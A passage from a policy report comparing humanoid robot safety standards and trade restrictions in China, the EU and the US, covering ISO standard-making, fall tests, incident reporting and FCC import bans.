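Western rules are also a poor standard for judging safety regulation. Perlo and colleagues concluded in 2025 that American, European and British policies did not adequately cover embodied AI, and called the overlap between the EU's AI and machinery rules confusing. The EU has since removed much of that overlap, but European makers still assess most machines themselves, so how strict the system is in practice depends on how often inspectors check their work.

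If the robot that kicked a boy in Urumqi had been sold in the EU as a general-purpose humanoid, its maker would have had to consider foreseeable misuse, which could include a show with children nearby. But EU machinery law excludes equipment made specifically for amusement parks, so a robot built for shows might have been exempt. In the United States, the robot could have been on sale without anyone checking whether its kick was safe, and the boy's parents could have sued. None of the three systems would have guaranteed a barrier around the robot.

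### Is China ahead because it has humanoid standards?

China has written more robot standards than anyone else, but the number of standards is a poor measure of safety. The Ministry of Commerce guide counts 144 current standards under China's main robot committee at the end of 2025, compared with 33 publications from ISO's robotics committee. Only three of the 144 carry the prefix for mandatory standards, two for industrial robots and one for self-balancing scooters.

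The six humanoid standards due in April 2027 put China ahead on common performance figures, such as grasping success and computing time. A buyer in Germany or Ohio has no comparable set of figures for humanoids. But the Chinese figures do not measure falls. The European requirement on power failure addresses that danger directly, and makers must meet it, although it sets only a general goal.

A specific standard is still worth having because a general goal leaves the maker and the inspector to argue about what is safe enough. ISO is closer than China to publishing a standard on robot balance. It has a committee draft, while China's mechanical standard is only a proposed project.

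A mandatory Chinese standard could then go further than ISO's, which will be voluntary and will not cover public places. It could apply to every new humanoid, including those that perform for children. If it included a demanding fall test, the Shenzhen company would have to pass it before selling the robot, even in China.

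## Agreeing on robot safety across borders

China, the EU and the United States all lack a test for what happens to people nearby when a humanoid falls. If they agreed on one, the Shenzhen company could run it once and show the result to its customers in Germany and Ohio. ISO is the obvious place to agree on a test, and Chinese experts already lead its work on humanoid data. But since July 2026 the United States has barred most new foreign-made humanoids regardless of test results, so a common standard would not be enough to open that market.

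### How ISO makes a robot standard

The members of ISO's robotics committee, ISO/TC 299, are national standards bodies with one vote each. A draft on datasets for training humanoids, ISO 26264-1, has gone through the first three of these steps unusually fast:

1. A member proposes a project. It goes ahead if two-thirds of the active members that vote are in favour and at least four or five of them, depending on the committee's size, promise to take part. British companies had until 3 December 2025 to comment on this proposal, according to MTA's *ISO/NP 26264-1*, a notice from a manufacturers' association.
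2. Experts from the countries taking part write a working draft. A convenor runs their meetings and a project leader looks after the text. DIN's *Humanoid robot datasets*, from Germany's standards body, gives 9 January 2026 as the start of the project. The working draft dates from 1 April, according to ISS's *ISO/WD 26264-1*, a Serbian listing.
3. Members comment on a committee draft, and the experts revise it. Consultation opened on 30 June 2026, according to DPS's *ISO/CD 26264-1*, an Albanian listing.
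4. ISO's members vote on a draft international standard. It passes if two-thirds of the active members that vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
5. ISO publishes the standard, sometimes after another vote. Each country then decides whether to adopt it.

If 30 active members voted in the fourth step, 20 would have to approve the draft and eight votes against would block it, so China could not pass or stop a standard alone. A country has more influence in the second step, because the first draft determines which subjects the other members discuss.

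### Where Chinese experts lead

Working group 16 of the robotics committee is writing ISO 26264-1. The group's convenor, Xuan Wu, and the project leader, Xiugong Qin, both work for RIAMB, a state-owned research institute in Beijing. They explain their aims in *Data Standards for Humanoid Robotics* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026). Its lead author is the same Shaoshan Liu who warned of governance lag.

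Liu and colleagues argue that robot data loses its meaning without context. A record of a moving arm is of little use to another company unless it also shows which robot moved, what it was trying to do, and whether it succeeded. The sensors' clocks and coordinates must also match. In their example, a person and a robot approach each other at a combined 2 metres per second. If the timing is uncertain by a tenth of a second, the gap between them is uncertain by 20 centimetres, which could decide whether an investigator concludes that the robot stopped in time.

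The draft covers datasets from planning to disposal, with requirements for quality, security and privacy. The article also proposes further parts on particular skills, including one for recording falls, the disturbances that caused them and how the robot recovered. Engineers need this evidence to design a fall test. But a data standard only covers records of what happened, so a company could meet it by documenting a dangerous robot well.

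The Pudong government's *China leads in establishing first global standard for humanoid robot data* (2026) presented the project in April as a standard that China had already launched, when it was still a working draft. The account lists 58 experts from 12 countries and regions, including the United States, Britain and Germany, but not how many came from China.

Chinese experts also led the ISO standard for testing how legged robots walk. Their role in the work on balancing robots, which will produce the safety rules for falls, is much less clear. Working group 12 handles this work, while separate groups cover general robot safety, industrial mobile robots and data on how contact injures people. China is an active member of the committee, so it can send experts to all of these groups and vote on what they write. ISO does not publish the names of working group experts, but engineers from American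 companies such as Agility Robotics and Boston Dynamics have been the most visible in group 12.

### Shared terms and test methods

The least demanding agreement would have countries test robots in the same way but choose their own pass marks. Governments have done this for cars. In 2014 a United Nations forum adopted a common laboratory test for cars' emissions and fuel use. The EU and China based their emissions tests on its driving cycle but set different limits.

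The countries already have ISO's vocabulary and the walking test. They still need a common definition of a humanoid, since MIIT's definition covers some wheeled machines that don't fit ISO's well. They also need a fall test, which could specify the floor, the position of a crash-test dummy and the points in the robot's stride at which the laboratory cuts the power. Laboratories in China, Europe and the United States could then test the same robot and compare results.

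Politics is a smaller obstacle than engineering to agreeing on test methods, because countries can use the same tests without having to accept each other's robots. If Chinese drafters offered their seven planned test methods for humanoids to ISO before finishing them, foreign engineers could suggest changes while the methods were still easy to revise.

### Identical standards

Countries can go further and adopt the same text. China, for example, took the text of its main safety standard for household appliances from an international standard that European countries also use. A kettle maker therefore faces similar requirements in China and Europe, apart from details such as plugs and voltage.

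Identical standards also need regular updating. China's standard for industrial robots still follows ISO's 2006 edition.

The new Chinese humanoid standards have no international counterpart, which raises a different problem. Officials wanted to guide the industry early, as E Lei told Beijing Daily, but foreign makers took little part in choosing the figures. If ISO later chose different figures, Chinese companies would have to redesign their tests or meet both sets.

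The proposed mandatory standard on mechanical safety is a chance to avoid this, because ISO's standard on balancing robots could be ready first. World Trade Organization rules generally require members to base technical regulations on relevant international standards where these are suitable. China could adopt ISO's requirements for factories and add its own for shops, streets and shows, which the ISO draft leaves out.

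### Accepting each other's test results

Even when countries have identical standards, a robot may have to undergo the same test three times. To avoid this, regulators need to trust each other's laboratories and sign an agreement that gives foreign test results legal force.

Electrical goods have a scheme in which a laboratory in one member country tests a product against an international standard, and certifiers in other member countries, including China, use the report instead of repeating most of the testing. In 2008 New Zealand and China also agreed to accept each other's test reports and certificates for some electrical products.

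Arrangements for accepting test results across borders could already cover a robot's charger, but not its balance, because there is no agreed test for balance. The EU has no mutual recognition agreement with China for machinery, so when a robot with a learned safety function needs outside assessment, a European body has to take responsibility for that assessment.

Lack of trust is another obstacle. A European regulator could take China's mass withdrawal of CCC certificates in 2026 as a sign of better enforcement or as a reason to repeat every test. Unannounced joint inspections and blind comparisons between laboratories would give the regulator better evidence for deciding how to respond.

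### Sharing incident reports

Aviation has the best-developed system for learning from accidents abroad. Under an international convention, the country where an airliner crashes leads the investigation, and the country where the aircraft was designed or built may take part. When a Boeing 737 crashed in southern China in 2022, American investigators joined the Chinese inquiry and helped recover data from the flight recorders. The system has limits, since China had still not published a final report three years later.

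A similar system for robots would need an agreed definition of an incident, a standard reporting form and a way to protect the injured person's privacy. It would also need reports to share, but China has no public register of robot injuries.

Governments already share some safety information about consumer products. Since 2006 the EU has sent Chinese authorities details of dangerous Chinese-made goods found in Europe, and these could include home robots. Such systems generally don't cover robots used in factories and shows. Robot makers may also resist sharing more information, because an injured American could use a report filed in China as evidence in a lawsuit. Aviation partly addresses this problem by keeping some investigation records out of court.

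### American restrictions on Chinese robots

The most important American measure came from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which authorises devices that emit radio waves. On 28 July 2026 the FCC (2026) added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment that security agencies consider an unacceptable risk. New models on the list cannot get the authorisation they need for import or sale. According to the law firm Fenwick's *FCC Bans New Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters*, the category includes humanoids, four-legged robots and autonomous mobile robots.

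The rule applies to robots made in any foreign country, but *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, says most people understand China to be the target.

Three other measures were at different stages in early December 2026.

| Measure | Effect on robots | Status |
|---|---|---|
| FCC Covered List | Bars new foreign-made models, with exemptions | In force since 28 July 2026 |
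| Annual defence bill, Section 163 of the House version | Would stop the Pentagon from buying, leasing or operating covered humanoids | House passed it in July; Congress had not finished the final bill |
| GUARD Act, H.R. 9129 | Would have security agencies review humanoids and robot dogs from adversary countries for the Covered List | Unveiled on 3 June; House hearing in July; not law |
| Section 232 action on robots and industrial machinery | Could lead to tariffs | Proclamation on 28 October; no tariffs yet; talks until 26 April 2027 |

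*US eyes ban on Chinese humanoid robots as US-China tech rivalry intensifies* (Chen, 2026) reports the House vote on the defence bill, and OODA Loop's piece of the same title summarises the clause. The Senate has its own version of the bill, so the House clause may change or disappear. The GUARD Act will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the new Congress begins in January 2027, though the FCC has already done much of what it would require.

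The tariff process began with the White House's *Adjusting Imports of Robotics, Industrial Machinery, and Their Parts and Components* (2026). The United States imports most of its factory robots, which makes tariffs expensive for American manufacturers (Stan, *Robot imports 'threaten to impair the national security', Trump says*, 2026). Sun gives the deadline for the talks in *Who Builds the Machines That Build the Machines?* (2026).

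The Shenzhen company can therefore sell its humanoid to the Ohio warehouse only if the FCC authorised the model before the ban or the Department of War grants an exemption, and a perfect score in a fall test would not change that. To get an exemption, the company would have to commit to moving production to the United States, according to the law firm Wiley's *Covered List Roundup*.

### Security and physical safety

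In Ripon Advance's *GUARD Act offered by Moolenaar, Obernolte targets robot imports* (2026), John Moolenaar, the bill's sponsor, argues for the restrictions by saying that Chinese robots contain backdoors and that their makers have links to the Chinese military and can undercut American companies because of subsidies. According to IANS's *US lawmakers target Chinese robots over security* (2026), lawmakers fear that China will come to dominate the robot market as it did the drone market.

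Researchers have found serious security flaws in several Chinese robots, so the concern about hacking has some basis. A laboratory can test a robot's software, but the maker can later replace it, so a government may reasonably care who controls the updates. However, place of production is a crude measure of this risk, because American-made robots can have the same flaws and moving a factory to the United States would not fix them.

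A November commentary on Huxiu, a Chinese business site, compares this approach with Europe's. The EU requires outside assessment of some learned safety functions, while the American rule depends on where the robot was made and how much of its value comes from American parts. The commentary puts the threshold for American parts at 65% of the robot's value. It also points out that the ban does not cover fixed industrial arms, which American factories need and can fence off.

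The ban could also make some robots less safe. Models that the FCC authorised earlier can stay on sale (FCC, 2026). Unitree says its existing major products keep their authorisation but future ones may not get it (Ma, 2026). If Unitree designs a new humanoid with better brakes, American customers may be able to buy only the old one.

Repairs and updates are uncertain too. The FCC allows software updates until at least 1 January 2029 if they protect consumers, according to Security Affairs' *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks*. Hardware changes can require a waiver, and the agency granted the first one for a robot only in October 2026. It should create a standing exemption for changes that reduce the risk of injury, whichever country the robot comes from.

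Europe has not imposed a comparable ban on humanoids. Its security rules for connected products apply wherever a maker is based, but in January 2026 the European Commission proposed powers to restrict high-risk foreign suppliers in critical sectors. Zhang cites a report that a leaked draft of an EU industrial law would add robotics to a list of "made in Europe" strategic sectors. If either measure covered humanoids, Chinese makers would have less reason to meet European safety standards, because compliance would no longer guarantee them access to the European market.

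### Is China writing the rules for its own companies?

One view is that China uses standards to win markets. The Pudong government says one aim of its local innovation centre is to integrate Chinese standards into the global system. According to a November 2026 headline on the Beijing news site that republished the interview with E, China was leading 29 international standards projects on the foundations of AI, and its standards were going abroad "as a system". Shanghai pays companies that lead the drafting of standards.

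Some of the same people work on both Chinese and international rules. Ning Ding, a co-author of the article on data standards, belongs to ISO's working group 16, and SESEC lists him as a member of MIIT's humanoid committee, which also includes robot makers. If a data format suited Chinese robots, their makers would not have to pay to convert their records, but foreign companies might.

The other view is that China is filling a gap, because no other country had proposed an international standard for humanoid datasets. China makes most of the world's humanoids, so its engineers encounter many problems first. By taking the project to ISO, it gave its competitors a chance to object. Liu and colleagues also say the standard is not meant to prescribe one type of robot or learning method, and their examples include large American datasets as well as AgiBot's.

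The record of who proposes standards partly supports the first view. Chinese experts led the work on walking tests and now lead the work on data, and a project leader can shape a text long before anyone votes on it. But any other active member can propose a project and supply a leader, so part of China's influence comes from being willing to do the work.

The voting rules favour the second view, because China needs broad support. In 2006 ISO's members rejected WAPI, a Chinese security standard for wireless networks, and approved a rival from the IEEE, a US-based engineering association. Votes are a weaker check on an obscure technical draft, since a country with no robot experts may approve it without close study. Britain's call for comments and Germany's expert group on datasets suggest that at least two countries are paying attention.

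In robot safety, China has mostly adopted ISO's text, as it did with the standards for industrial and personal care robots. For datasets, ISO may be adopting Chinese text, but ISO 26264-1 is still a draft. Comparing the draft with earlier Chinese documents would show how much of it came from China, and comparing it with the final version would show how much other countries changed. Patents also matter because, if following the standard required a patented method, the patent's owner could profit from every company that used the method, even if ISO's rules obliged the owner to license it on reasonable terms.

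So far, China appears to be seeking influence over data and performance tests by legitimate means, with obvious benefits for its companies. There is little evidence that it is weakening international rules on physical safety. China could also set standards without winning votes, since, as Zhang points out, exports of affordable robots carry Chinese technical systems into developing countries. If a factory in Vietnam buys 50 Chinese humanoids with Chinese chargers, software and test reports, its next supplier will have to make its robots compatible with them, even if ISO has published different standards.

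Zhang therefore recommends protecting the most sensitive uses while keeping minimal agreement on basic safety and incident reporting. This is more realistic than a single worldwide approval. For example, the United States can keep Chinese humanoids off military bases and still use the same fall test as China.

### Could the US–China AI channel cover robots?

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents. Axios described the talks as a "super intelligence" dialogue, which suggests they are mainly about the most powerful AI models. When the two presidents met again in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

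Whether the channel could cover robots depends on what the governments count as an AI incident. The kick in Xiangyang probably would not qualify, because the museum blamed an operator who misjudged the distance. The robot that left its route in Chengdu might qualify if its software was at fault. The channel would be most useful if a faulty or hijacked update reached thousands of robots in both countries on the same day. Officials would need to warn each other within hours, but an ordinary exchange between product regulators could take weeks.

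China's limits on sending unpublished details of security flaws abroad could delay a warning about a flaw in a robot, and an American hospital using that robot might not learn of it in time. The two governments could agree to let officials share which models and software versions are affected and what emergency precautions to take, without explaining how to exploit the flaw.

Ordinary injuries need a slower and less political route. SAMR and the American Consumer Product Safety Commission could exchange short injury reports in a common format without first lifting the import ban or agreeing on a safety standard. They could start with the Unitree robots that remain legal to sell in both countries, because a fault that injures someone in China may also be present in robots in the United States.
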